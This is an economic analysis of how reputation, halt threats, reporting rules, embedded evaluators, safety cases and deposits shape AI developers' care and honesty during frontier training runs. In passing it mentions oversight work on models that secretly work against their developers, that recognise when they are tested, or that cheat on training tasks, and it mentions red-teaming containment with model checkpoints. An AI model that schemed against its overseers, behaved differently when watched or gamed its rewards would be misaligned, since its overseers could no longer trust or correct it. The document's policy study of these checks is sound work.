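Economists first studied this motive in employees. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, asks whether managers who care about their future wages will work hard without a bonus. In his model of *career concerns*, a manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. At the start nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's talent. Employers pay in advance whatever they expect the manager to produce. Extra effort today raises output, which makes the manager look more talented and raises tomorrow's wage.

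If there are only two periods, the manager makes no effort in the second, because no later wage depends on it. In the first, the manager works up to the point where

marginal cost of effort = discount factor × weight that new evidence receives.

The weight is n/(h + n), where *h* measures how precisely employers already know the manager's talent and *n* measures how precisely one period's output reveals it. Suppose the manager values next year's wage at 90% of this year's, and employers learn as much from one period's output as they already knew. The weight is then 1/2, and the manager stops when another unit of effort would cost 0.45. It would be efficient to continue until another unit cost 1, the value of the extra output. If employers already know nine times as much as they learn from one period's output, the weight is 1/10 and the manager stops at 0.09.

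Effort fades over a long career for the same reason. If the first year's output gets a weight of 1/2, the second year's gets 1/3 and the tenth year's gets 1/11. Once employers know the manager's talent almost exactly, extra effort barely changes their opinion. Holmstrom therefore expects people to work hardest when they are young. He cites a study of productivity by age that supports this, though he does not find its evidence overwhelming.

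Employers know how much of this effort to expect and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them. But the manager still can't ease off, since employers would mistake the lower output for a lack of talent. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race. A developer is in a similar position if the regulator expects care, because the extra incidents from carelessness will look like incompetence.

A regulator can only allow the next stage or stop it, so a better reputation helps the developer only if it changes that decision. A manager's wage, by contrast, rises a little with every small improvement in reputation.

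### The range in which care pays

Suppose the regulator has allowed the first stage and expects competent developers to take care. The result of that stage then affects the regulator's next decision only if the developer's reputation is between 0.5 and 0.857, as the calculation of the stopping threshold showed.

Inside this range, care raises a competent developer's chance of a clean stage from 75% to 90%. The extra 15 percentage points in its chance of winning permission are worth 1.5 to the developer, more than the 1 it gives up by taking care, so it takes care. Below 0.5, the regulator will stop the run whatever happens, so the developer gains nothing from care. Above 0.857, the regulator will forgive one incident. Forgiving it is the right decision at that point, but a developer that foresees this has no reason to prevent the incident.

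If the regulator expects the developer to take no care, a clean first stage is weaker evidence of competence and an incident is weaker evidence of incompetence. The range in which the first stage affects the regulator's decision is therefore narrower, from 0.545 to 0.706.

| Reputation before the first stage | If the regulator expects care | If the regulator expects no care |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | It stops the run either way, so care does not pay | It stops the run either way, so care does not pay |
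| 0.5 to 0.545 | Care pays | It stops the run either way, so care does not pay |
| 0.545 to 0.706 | Care pays | Care pays, so the expectation is wrong |
| 0.706 to 0.857 | Care pays | It continues either way, so care does not pay |
| Above 0.857 | It continues either way, so care does not pay | It continues either way, so care does not pay |

When a developer's reputation is between 0.5 and 0.545 or between 0.706 and 0.857, the regulator's expectation about whether the developer will take care is self-fulfilling. At a reputation of 0.8, for example, if the regulator expects care, an incident lowers the developer's reputation to 0.5 and ends the run, so a competent developer takes care. If the regulator expects no care, an incident lowers the reputation only to 0.71 and the run continues, so the developer has no reason to be careful. *Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and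 Hörner, 2017) describes the same effect in earlier work by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole. Failure damages a person's reputation more when others expect them to work hard, which gives them a stronger reason to do so.

The developer at 0.8 would prefer the regulator to expect no care. It would then get 10 for certain, whereas with care it gets 10 only 90% of the time and always loses 1, for an average of 8. Society does slightly better with care, because the regulator can then screen out some incompetent developers after the first stage. The second stage is worth an average of 1.08 to society with care and 1.00 without.

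At 0.52, by contrast, the developer does better if the regulator expects care, getting 8 on average rather than nothing. But a regulator that follows the best rule would not let a developer start below 0.558, so the lower range matters mainly for runs already under way when the regulator gets its powers. For developers with good reputations, a published standard of care might help by making clear what the regulator expects.

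These results depend on the value of permission, the cost of care and the possible harm. If permission were worth less than about 6.7 to the developer, or if care cost more than 1.5, no competent developer would take care, whatever its reputation. The possible harm moves the threshold. If an incompetent developer's stage causes a loss of 98, the threat of a halt encourages care only at reputations between about 0.970 and 0.995. A regulator that fears a catastrophe would stop nearly every developer before effort could make a difference, so it should not count on the threat of a halt to make developers of doubtful competence careful.

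The threat of a halt also doesn't encourage care in the last stage, because no further permission depends on it. This does no harm in the example, where care affects only the chance of an incident. In a real run, the last stage may involve the most capable model, and carelessness could be harmful. If a competent developer's second stage is worth only +1 without care, the threshold for allowing it rises to 0.75, and the range in which the first stage matters rises to 0.667–0.923.

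### Competent and inept firms

The manager in Holmstrom's model doesn't know their own talent, but a developer probably has a fair idea of its competence. Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, study firms that know whether they are competent. An inept firm can make only a low effort, while a competent firm can choose between high and low effort. Customers see noisy signs of that choice, so competent firms work hard to avoid being mistaken for inept ones.

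Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture notes, that this motive can disappear if a firm's type never changes. After many good results, customers are almost certain that the firm is competent. One bad result would barely change their minds, so the firm makes less effort. But in this model a competent firm that makes no effort is no better than an inept one. Customers expect the firm to stop trying, so they won't pay extra for a good reputation, and the firm has no reason to build one. Holmstrom's manager still has a reason to build a reputation because talent is valuable even without effort.

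The example resembles Holmstrom's model in this respect, since a competent developer's stage is worth +2 even if the developer takes no care. If a careless stage were worth −3 whoever ran it, the regulator would refuse every developer the second stage, knowing that none would take care in it. No developer would take care in the first stage either, since doing so could not win permission for the second.

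In Mailath and Samuelson's model, competent firms still have a reason to work hard because firms occasionally leave the market and pass their names on to others, which may be inept. Customers can therefore never be sure that a firm is competent, and a bad result always damages its reputation. If effort is not too burdensome, competent firms may always work hard. But it is also possible that none of them ever do, because customers who expect no effort won't pay for it.

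In these models, effort affects only current results, but some of a developer's effort lasts longer. A containment system that engineers built last year protects this year's run, even if they have since become less careful. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) analyses investment of this kind. In the paper's model, a firm's quality depends on its past investment, and its reputation is the market's belief about that quality.

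In the model, firms' effort follows opposite patterns depending on how customers learn about quality. If customers learn from breakthroughs that only a high-quality firm can achieve, firms invest when their reputation is low and slack off when it is high. This is because a breakthrough raises any reputation to the maximum, so firms with poor reputations gain the most from one. Reputations therefore rise and fall in cycles. If customers instead learn from breakdowns that only a low-quality firm can suffer, firms with good reputations have the most to lose, so they keep investing while firms with poor reputations give up. Over time, firms end up either fully trusted or not trusted at all. The reputation below which firms give up can depend on what customers expect, as it does near the edges of the range in the example.

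Incidents in a training run resemble breakdowns, but they are weaker evidence. In the example, competent developers have incidents too, so the regulator forgives one from a developer it trusts highly. In the breakdown model, a single failure proves low quality, so even a highly trusted firm has reason to avoid one. In both, developers with poor reputations have little reason to invest in safety, which is dangerous if such a developer still holds a capable model.

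Evidence of success could give these developers a reason to try. For instance, an outside team might certify that a developer's containment withstood an attack that usually succeeds. A developer with a poor reputation would gain the most from passing such a test. A regulator that only counts incidents gives it no comparable opportunity.

### When dismissal ends the relationship

A halt ends the training run, so it is closer to a dismissal than to a disappointed customer paying less next time. *Job Insecurity* (Kuvalekar and Lipnowski, 2020) models dismissal using a firm and a worker who earns a fixed wage and wants only to keep the job. Neither side knows whether the worker suits the job. At each moment the worker chooses an action, which the firm can see. A higher action produces more on average and reveals more about whether the worker is suitable, and it is no harder for the worker.

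A worker whose job is fairly secure chooses the lowest action, because new information could lead to dismissal and can do little to improve a job that is already safe. Once the worker's reputation falls low enough, the firm starts dismissing at random, and the worker responds by producing just enough to be worth keeping. A worker on the brink of certain dismissal would take the highest action in a last attempt to avoid it. Productivity is therefore lowest when the job is moderately secure. Very secure workers also choose the lowest action, but they are more productive because they are more likely to suit the job.

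Workers in danger of losing their jobs work harder, but the firm's profits are the same as if every worker always chose the lowest action, because the firm cannot promise to keep a worker after bad news. If it could promise a job for life, the worker would willingly choose the highest action, but the firm would have to keep some unsuitable workers.

Kuvalekar and Lipnowski point to several studies in which employees' effort fell once their probation ended, which fits the model. In the wider research, some studies find that job insecurity raises productivity and others find that it lowers productivity. All of this evidence is about individual employees, and a company with thousands of staff may respond differently.

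The example contains the same conflict over information. If the first stage revealed nothing, the regulator would allow the second stage for any developer at 0.6 or above. A competent developer at 0.7 would then get 10 for certain, rather than the average of 8 it would get if the regulator expected it to take care and judged it by the results. It would therefore prefer a first stage that revealed as little as possible, such as one with easy tests. A competent developer at 0.55 would prefer an informative stage, because an uninformative one would guarantee a halt. A regulator should therefore be wary of letting developers just above the threshold choose their own tests.

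Bonatti and Hörner study a worker who has until a deadline to achieve a breakthrough, which only an able worker can do. In the meantime, the worker receives a wage based on what employers expect. This wage gives the worker less reason to hurry, so the worker makes too little effort and makes it too late. Without a breakthrough, effort rises at first and later falls as everyone loses faith in the worker's ability. The same pattern holds if able workers know they are able, while those who know they are not make no effort.

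Without a penalty for failure, a worker on probation reduces effort to zero by the deadline. With a penalty, the worker continues to the point where the marginal cost of effort equals the penalty multiplied by the worker's own estimate of the chance of being able. If the penalty is 10, a worker who sees a 50% chance accepts a marginal cost of 5, and one who sees a 10% chance accepts only 1. A threatened halt would similarly do little to motivate a developer that had come to doubt its own competence.

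Watching the effort directly does not necessarily solve the problem. In Bonatti and Hörner's version with visible effort, the worker tends to do nothing at first and work hard only near the end, although it would be more efficient to work hard first. A developer that earns well from its existing models while the regulator reviews its next run might similarly delay its effort.

The response to a possible halt also depends on how quickly effort takes effect. In a later model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics*, firms that fail to build a reputation leave the market, and they stop investing in quality as that point approaches. Kuvalekar and Lipnowski's worker does the opposite near dismissal, but that worker's action is free and takes effect at once. Investment in quality costs money now and may bring returns only after the firm has left the market. A developer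 close to a halt might therefore assign more staff to watch the current run and abandon a security project that would take a year. The regulator would see more effort even though the developer was becoming less safe in the long term.

### When the right action looks bad

Effort can improve a reputation without being useful. Holmstrom gives the example of students who work hard for grades in a course that teaches them nothing of value. Mailath and Samuelson (1998), in *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be*, find that a competent firm may not choose the most efficient level of effort when trying to distinguish itself from inept firms. A developer that fears a halt might concentrate on preventing common, visible incidents and neglect the risk of a rare catastrophe, which would not show in its record until the catastrophe happened.

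*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that concern for reputation can make a good agent do the wrong thing. In the model, cars need either a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic did, but not whether the cars needed them.

Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and to a good mechanic, and the wrong one is worth −2 to each. The good mechanic has replaced 99 engines in a row, and replacing one more would drive customers away for good. The next car does need a new engine. If the mechanic replaces it, the gain is 1 today and nothing afterwards. A useless tune-up would lose 2 today, but it would prove that the mechanic is good, because a bad one never does tune-ups. Every later car would then bring a gain of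 1. A good mechanic will do the useless tune-up if the future counts for at least three quarters of the total payoff.

Customers can work this out too, so nobody brings in a car after 99 engine replacements. The mechanic would then avoid replacing the 99th engine, because doing so would drive customers away, so customers stay away after 98. The same reasoning applies back to the first car, so the mechanic never gets any work, even if customers initially think the mechanic is very unlikely to be bad. This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, some might hire the mechanic occasionally, but the benefit shrinks towards zero as the mechanic puts more weight on the future.

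A developer may face the same problem when it should pause a run or report a fault. In the earlier illustration, where competent developers pause after 90% of incidents and incompetent ones after 30%, a pause lowers a developer's reputation if the regulator did not already know about the incident. A developer with a reputation of 0.64 falls to 0.57 and loses the second stage if it pauses, but stays above 0.6 if it carries on. Because permission is worth 10, a competent developer has a strong reason not to pause.

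A developer with a reputation above 0.67 can pause without ruining it, but only while the regulator believes that competent developers pause. If the regulator comes to believe that only incompetent developers still pause, a single pause will ruin any developer's reputation. Competent developers then stop pausing, which confirms the regulator's belief.

The incentive reverses if the regulator can see incidents for itself. On the same figures, a developer that starts between 0.67 and 0.98 and has an incident the regulator knows about keeps its run only if it pauses. A regulator that wants competent developers to pause therefore needs its own way to detect incidents. Otherwise, it may punish them for pausing. Developers may also falsify their records, and independent detection would make that harder.

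Wanting to look competent can also discourage people from disagreeing with the majority. Wolitzky describes a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which a financial adviser wants clients to think she is well informed. If most people expect one asset to do better, she may recommend it even when her own information favours the other, because well-informed advisers usually agree with the majority. A safety team could feel the same pressure if it wants to stop a run when everyone else in the industry considers such runs safe.

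Ely and Välimäki's result may be too pessimistic for a regulator. Each of their motorists cares only about one repair, so none will accept a loss to help future customers learn about the mechanic. Ely and Välimäki show that the market can avoid collapse if all the parties have long-term aims. A regulator that oversees many runs can accept the risk of continuing to work with a developer after a justified pause. According to Wolitzky, later work by Ely, Fudenberg and Levine shows that the market can also survive if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic always does the right repair, regardless of the effect on the mechanic's reputation. A developer that had committed itself to pausing under stated conditions might play a similar role if outsiders believed it would keep that commitment.

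Real repair shops face pressure from their customers. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. The mechanism is simpler than Ely and Välimäki's, because drivers just want to pass. But the study shows that a reputation for leniency can attract customers when the people who choose the inspector don't want bad news. The same concern applies to auditors that depend on AI developers for business.

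### Investors, customers and changing staff

Developers also answer to people other than the regulator, which could give them a reason to take care when the threat of a halt does not. In the example, care lowers a competent developer's chance of an incident by 0.15. If an incident would lose the developer customers worth more than about 6.7, taking care would be worthwhile at every reputation, including those above 0.857. A deposit that the developer forfeits after an incident could have a similar effect.

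Investors and customers may instead discourage care, since a model's release date may matter more to them than containment failures that never affect them. If taking care delayed a release and the developer lost another 1 in investors' confidence as a result, it would lose 2 in total by taking care. The threat of a halt, worth at most 1.5, would then be too weak to make the developer take care.

*Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* (2016) argues that when buyers can't tell good products from bad, simple regulation can strengthen the market's own incentives by helping buyers learn which firms deserve a good reputation. Publishing verified incident reports could do the same for AI developers' customers, who currently see little of the training. This would help only if customers cared enough about the incidents to change supplier.

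A developer's competence depends partly on its staff, so it can also change. Holmstrom finds that changes in a manager's talent preserve the motive to work, because employers never become certain of that talent. Suppose the manager again values next year's wage at 90% of this year's. If talent's random yearly change is typically as large as the luck in output, effort settles where the disutility of another unit is 0.85, not far below the efficient level of 1. If the change is typically a tenth as large, the figure is about 0.46. If talent never changes, effort eventually falls to zero.

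Staff changes within a single run, however, weaken the link between a developer's care in the first stage and its permission to start the second. Suppose there is a 20% chance that key staff leave between the two stages, and that the new team is as likely to be competent as the regulator originally thought the old one was. The first stage is then weaker evidence of how competent the second-stage team will be, and the range in which taking care benefits the developer shrinks from 0.5–0.857 to about 0.52–0.83. A developer just above that range could have an incident and still get permission, because the regulator would allow for the chance that a better team had taken over.

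## Why developers hide problems, and how to get them reported

So far, the regulator in the example has seen every incident. A real regulator often learns of an incident only if the developer reports it. If the regulator halts runs after reported incidents, developers have a good reason not to report them.

Suppose a competent developer with a reputation of 0.7 has an incident in the first stage. If it reports the incident, its reputation falls to 0.37 and it loses the second stage, which is worth 10 to it. If it says nothing and the regulator believes the stage was clean, its reputation rises to 0.78. If the regulator has a 25% chance of discovering a hidden incident in time to stop the run, the developer loses 2.5 on average by hiding the incident and 10 by reporting it. To make reporting the better choice, the regulator would have to add a fine for concealment of at least 30 on the same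 scale.

Developers that can hide incidents also have less reason to prevent them. With honest reporting, taking care in the first stage brings this developer a gain of 1.5 and a loss of 1. If it can hide incidents and there is no fine, care benefits it only when the regulator would have discovered the incident, so care is worthwhile only if the regulator discovers at least two-thirds of hidden incidents.

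Honest developers also suffer when the regulator expects every developer to hide its incidents successfully. The regulator then learns nothing from a clean first stage, so the threshold for starting a run rises from 0.558 to 0.6. A developer at 0.58 that would have reported every incident can no longer start, because the regulator can't distinguish it from one that would hide them.

### Manipulation near the threshold

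*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem between an investor and a startup. The startup knows whether it is worth funding, but the investor sees only a stream of noisy performance reports. A good startup's reports show steady growth on average. A bad startup's reports show no growth on average unless it pays to inflate them, for example with promotions that attract users for a while. Inflating the reports does not improve the business. From time to time, the investor gets a chance to withdraw permanently. It wants to leave a bad startup and stay with a good one, while both kinds of startup want to keep their funding for as long as possible.

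In equilibrium, the investor pulls out if the startup's reputation is below a cutoff. A very impatient bad startup never inflates its reports, because the effort comes before the benefit. A bad startup with a discount rate below a critical value inflates them when its reputation is middling, and most of all at the investor's cutoff. More startups are patient enough to do this when reports are easier to inflate, when they contain less noise, and when the investor can leave more often.

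In one of the paper's numerical examples, the investor gets about two chances a year to leave, if one unit of time is a year. By the paper's formula, a bad startup will then manipulate its reports if it values income a year from now at more than about 23% of the same income today. The startup in the example is more patient than that, and it starts to inflate its reports when its reputation falls to about 0.81 and gives up below about 0.37. The investor pulls out below about 0.44. At that point, manipulation closes more than 80% of the gap between the bad startup's reports and a good startup's, so the investor would need at least 25 times as long to tell them apart as it would without manipulation.

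Manipulation is greatest at the cutoff because a slight change in the investor's opinion there can decide whether the funding continues. A regulator should therefore expect evidence from a developer to be least reliable when the developer's reputation is near the cutoff for halting. In the training example, suppose an incompetent developer with a reputation of 0.6 hides half of its incidents and the regulator allows for this. A clean stage then raises its reputation to 0.63 instead of 0.69, and a reported incident lowers it to 0.43 instead of 0.27.

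The investor may even see better reports as the startup approaches the cutoff. Ekmekci and colleagues point to Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that reported a 470% rise in items sold in late 2019 and lost 75% of its market value the following April, when it admitted to fabricating sales. A few famous frauds are weak evidence for the theory, but they show that a sudden improvement can offer little reassurance. In the training example, the threat of a halt also encourages care mainly when the developer's reputation is middling. When a borderline developer's record improves, the regulator cannot tell whether the developer has become more careful or better at hiding incidents.

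More precise reports do not necessarily solve this. If the investor can act quickly, a bad startup imitates a good one almost perfectly when reports are very precise, and the investor does no better than with no reports at all. Slower decisions can help by making manipulation less worthwhile. The paper suggests that a deadline, a grace period or a very large fine might also help. But a bad report does its investor no direct harm, whereas an incident during training can do harm, so a grace period is safer if the run is paused. The model also covers only a hidden type and hidden manipulation, and leaves out the care a developer could take to be safer.

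### Persuading a regulator to wait

A developer can also influence the regulator without falsifying anything, by choosing what to investigate and when to release the results. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) analyses an agent that wants a principal to delay a decision and controls what information the principal receives. Neither has private information at the start. The agent does best by promising to reveal everything later, because this gives the principal a reason to wait. If the agent cannot commit to that promise and badly wants the delay, it releases information gradually.

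A simpler version fits the training example. Suppose a developer does not know whether it is competent, has a reputation of 0.55 and wants permission for the last stage. It chooses a test that all competent developers and 81% of incompetent ones pass. It has a 92% chance of passing, which would raise its reputation to 0.6, just enough for permission. The developer reports every result truthfully, but the stages that the regulator allows are worth nothing to society on average. A test that only competent developers passed would lead to permission 55% of the time and be worth 1.1 to society on average.

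This is another reason for the regulator to choose the important tests itself. It should also set the date for the results in advance. If a developer promises decisive evidence next month, that may be a good reason to pause the run until then, but it is a much worse reason to allow another stage in the meantime.

### Making it cheaper to report

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell propose a lower fine for offenders who report themselves, set slightly below what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Suppose the fine for a hidden offence is 40 and the authorities discover a quarter of them. The expected fine is 10, so a fine of just under 10 for reported offences will persuade offenders to come forward. Offenders still pay almost as much on average, so the law still deters them, and the authorities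 no longer have to investigate those who report.

By this standard, an automatic halt is far too harsh a response to a report. The regulator could instead pause the run and audit the developer. Suppose the developer loses 1 from the pause, and that 90% of competent developers and 35% of incompetent ones pass the audit. The audit is then just accurate enough that passing it raises a developer's reputation from 0.37 back to 0.6. A competent developer that reports loses 1 from the pause and an average of 1 from the 10% chance of failing the audit and losing the second stage. This total of 2 is less than the 2.5 it would lose by staying silent. An incompetent developer would lose 7.5 by reporting, so it stays silent unless the fine for concealment is at least 20.

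With a smaller fine, a developer's willingness to report would be evidence of competence. But the regulator would have to keep auditing developers who reported. If it accepted reports as proof of competence instead of auditing, incompetent developers would report too.

Reports would still not show whether low ability or low effort caused an incident. This remedy also fails if the developer never noticed the incident. Worse, a duty to report can make a developer reluctant to look for problems. The regulator could respond by requiring a minimum standard of monitoring and penalising developers for missing incidents that such monitoring would have caught.

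### Protecting the people who report

Aviation separates safety reports from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and others. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

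Anonymous reporting would work well for learning about hazards that affect the whole industry, such as a flaw in widely used containment software. It would reveal little about a particular developer's ability or effort, because the regulator would not know which developer a report concerned. With only a few frontier developers, removing names might not hide the company's identity. And if the regulator promised never to act on the reports, it could not use them to halt a dangerous run.

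Whistleblowers can give the regulator evidence about a specific company. They are especially useful for judging effort, since staff know whether managers ignored an alert or cut short a safety review. Staff may also know that nobody on a team understands a system well enough to contain it. California already protects some AI whistleblowers, and the governor's panel wants to extend that protection to contractors and former employees, as CalMatters reports. Contractors matter because developers sometimes hire outside firms to run their tests.

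Legal protection may not be enough to get people to speak up. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi discusses three OpenAI safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He argues that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from being open with outsiders. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that an outside supervisor should see who objected to a decision, while the public sees only that someone did. They compare this protection to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production without being punished.

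Whistleblowing also depends on someone inside the company recognising the problem. An incompetent team may have nothing to disclose because it believes its safeguards work.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who work alongside a developer's staff may notice problems the staff have missed. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company.

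Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can publish findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these findings, but it can remove certain kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to the removals.

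This arrangement could reveal both the developer's ability and its effort, because an evaluator who stays for months can see how engineers respond to an alert on an ordinary day. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

METR still cannot see customer data, model architecture details or legally privileged information. If Anthropic's lawyers led the inquiry into an incident, some of the most useful findings might be privileged. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, but those inspectors have a regulator's powers behind them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop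 anything. That would matter less if evaluators had a duty to warn a regulator that could halt the run.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations (thezvi describes the agreements in detail). Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's researchers.

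thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots that restrict whom the evaluators can talk to, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If he is right, they will reveal something about OpenAI's ability to align and monitor its models but little about its effort. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses, which at least tells readers that something is missing. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and both METR and Transluce expect to do further assessments.

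### Auditors assigned by the state

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may soften its conclusions. METR acknowledged this risk in testimony about "soft pressure", CalMatters reported. Reuters reports that experts have a similar concern about evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would still choose their evaluators. They would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, while governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure that they had funding and access.

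Some evidence from another industry indicates that state assignment, which California's panel suggested considering, could help. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant than auditors the factories hired in the usual way. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show that assignment alone would have worked.

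Having the state assign auditors makes their findings about a developer's ability or effort more believable, but it adds no new kind of evidence. Assignment would work less well for frontier AI than for factories because few organisations have the necessary skills. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an auditor sent to one of them this year may hope for a voluntary contract with the other next year. If the state avoided everyone with such ties, it might have to send auditors who understood too little to find anything.

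### Safety cases for training

According to Buhl and colleagues, reviewers of a safety case should presume that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer must state what counts as safe enough and the conditions under which its argument holds. It must also explain why its completed tests justify continuing, not just list them.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for frontier RL runs treats full safety cases as something to build towards. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigations when a model misbehaves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the safeguards. Developers would check their training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and use checkpoints of the model to attack the systems that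 contain it. They would also store records of the agents' actions that nobody can later alter, which would make manipulation harder for the developer as well as for its agents.

Under OpenAI's proposed principles, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese-language news report, lists the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. This would protect against inattentive staff, but not against monitors that fail to raise an alert.

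Performance reviews for the leaders responsible for a run would also cover the safety case and the response to any incident. That gives them a reason to take care, but it could also give them the same incentive to hide problems that developers have, since a manager whose bonus suffers after every reported incident has a reason to discourage reports. The company would do better to judge managers by how quickly they found and disclosed a problem than by how many incidents they had.

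A safety case shows a developer's ability better than its effort. A developer that cannot explain why its containment should hold probably does not understand it well enough. But a company can write a good plan for responding to alerts and then fail to follow it, so the regulator also needs records of what staff did. By November, OpenAI had said it had introduced safety cases and that an internal advisory group might review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. These reviewers could catch mistakes, but they all belong to OpenAI or its foundation. At least one outside organisation will have access to safety case documents through Transluce's assessment.

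Critics of safety cases in other industries say these documents can create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The developer also chooses the argument and most of the evidence, so it has the same opportunity as the agent who persuades a principal to wait. A regulator could reduce this advantage by asking for results that count against the case and having its own experts try to refute it. thezvi thinks OpenAI's proposal would be a large improvement if the company fully implemented it, but doubts whether it would be enough.

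On 1 December a news report described a further proposal from OpenAI, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The company suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A developer close to a threshold would have a strong incentive to choose a measurement method that kept its model just below it. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because the company calculated them with internal code. The proposal also leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced, and any regulator enforcing them would need to measure the models itself.

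## Deposits, menus and staged approval

A regulator can learn more about a developer from evaluators and safety cases, and also from the terms the developer is willing to accept. Economists call this second approach *screening*. The side that lacks information offers terms that suit one kind of applicant and put off another, so the applicants' choices reveal what they know. For example, a car insurer can sell a cheap policy that leaves the driver to pay most of any repair, which drivers who expect to crash will tend to avoid.

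### A deposit that only a competent developer would risk

Suppose a training run has a single stage and is worth 10 to the developer. The developer pays a deposit, *D*, before the run starts and gets it back unless an incident occurs. An incompetent developer has an incident 40% of the time, so it expects to gain 10 − 0.4D and does not apply if the deposit exceeds 25. A competent developer that takes care spends 1 on doing so and has an incident 10% of the time. It expects to gain 10 − 1 − 0.1D, so it applies if the deposit is below 90. As with the loss of customers, taking care is worthwhile if an incident would cost the developer more than about 6.7. Any deposit between 25 and 90 keeps incompetent developers out and makes competent ones careful.

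The regulator doesn't need to know any developer's reputation for a deposit to work. If half of all developers are competent, a regulator relying on the break-even threshold of 0.6 would refuse them all. With a deposit of 60, the competent half apply and society gains 2 from each. The regulator also needs only a rough idea of what the run is worth to the developer, because a deposit of 60 separates competent developers from incompetent ones for any run worth between 7 and 24.

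The regulator can offer a *menu* instead of a single option. Suppose developers can choose between the full run with a deposit of 30 and a small, closely contained run with no deposit, which is worth 2 to them. A competent developer expects to gain 6 from the full run and chooses it, while an incompetent one expects to lose 2 from it and chooses the small run. The small run lets developers that doubt their own ability build a record, but it must be worth no more than 6, or competent developers would choose it too.

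### What breaks the deposit

Some developers could not afford the deposit. In the example, it must exceed 2.5 times the run's value to the developer, so a run worth $10 billion would need a deposit of over $25 billion. If the regulator asked for only $20 billion, competent developers would still take care, but incompetent ones would expect to gain $2 billion and would apply. A deposit can therefore be large enough to solve the problem of hidden effort but too small to solve the problem of hidden ability. An insurer could provide the money, but it would then have to judge the developer's competence itself. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

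The deposit also has to depend on something that happens fairly often. If the only warning were a catastrophe, and a stage run by an incompetent developer had a 5% chance of one, the deposit would have to exceed 200 to deter that developer. At a 1% chance, it would have to exceed 1,000. No company could pay for the worst outcomes governments fear, and the money would not undo them.

A developer may misjudge its own ability. With a deposit of 60, a developer applies if it thinks its chance of being competent is above 83%. An incompetent developer that is 90% sure it is competent will apply, while a competent one that is only 80% sure will not. The deposit therefore screens for confidence, which is useful only if more confident developers are more likely to be competent.

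Imperfect screening can still help when the possible harm is moderate. Suppose half of developers are competent, all the competent ones apply, and a third of the incompetent ones do too. An applicant then has a 75% chance of being competent, above the break-even point of 60%. But if a stage run by an incompetent developer loses 98 instead of 3, the break-even point rises to 98%. Even if 60% of developers were competent, the deposit would have to deter about 97% of the incompetent ones to reach that point.

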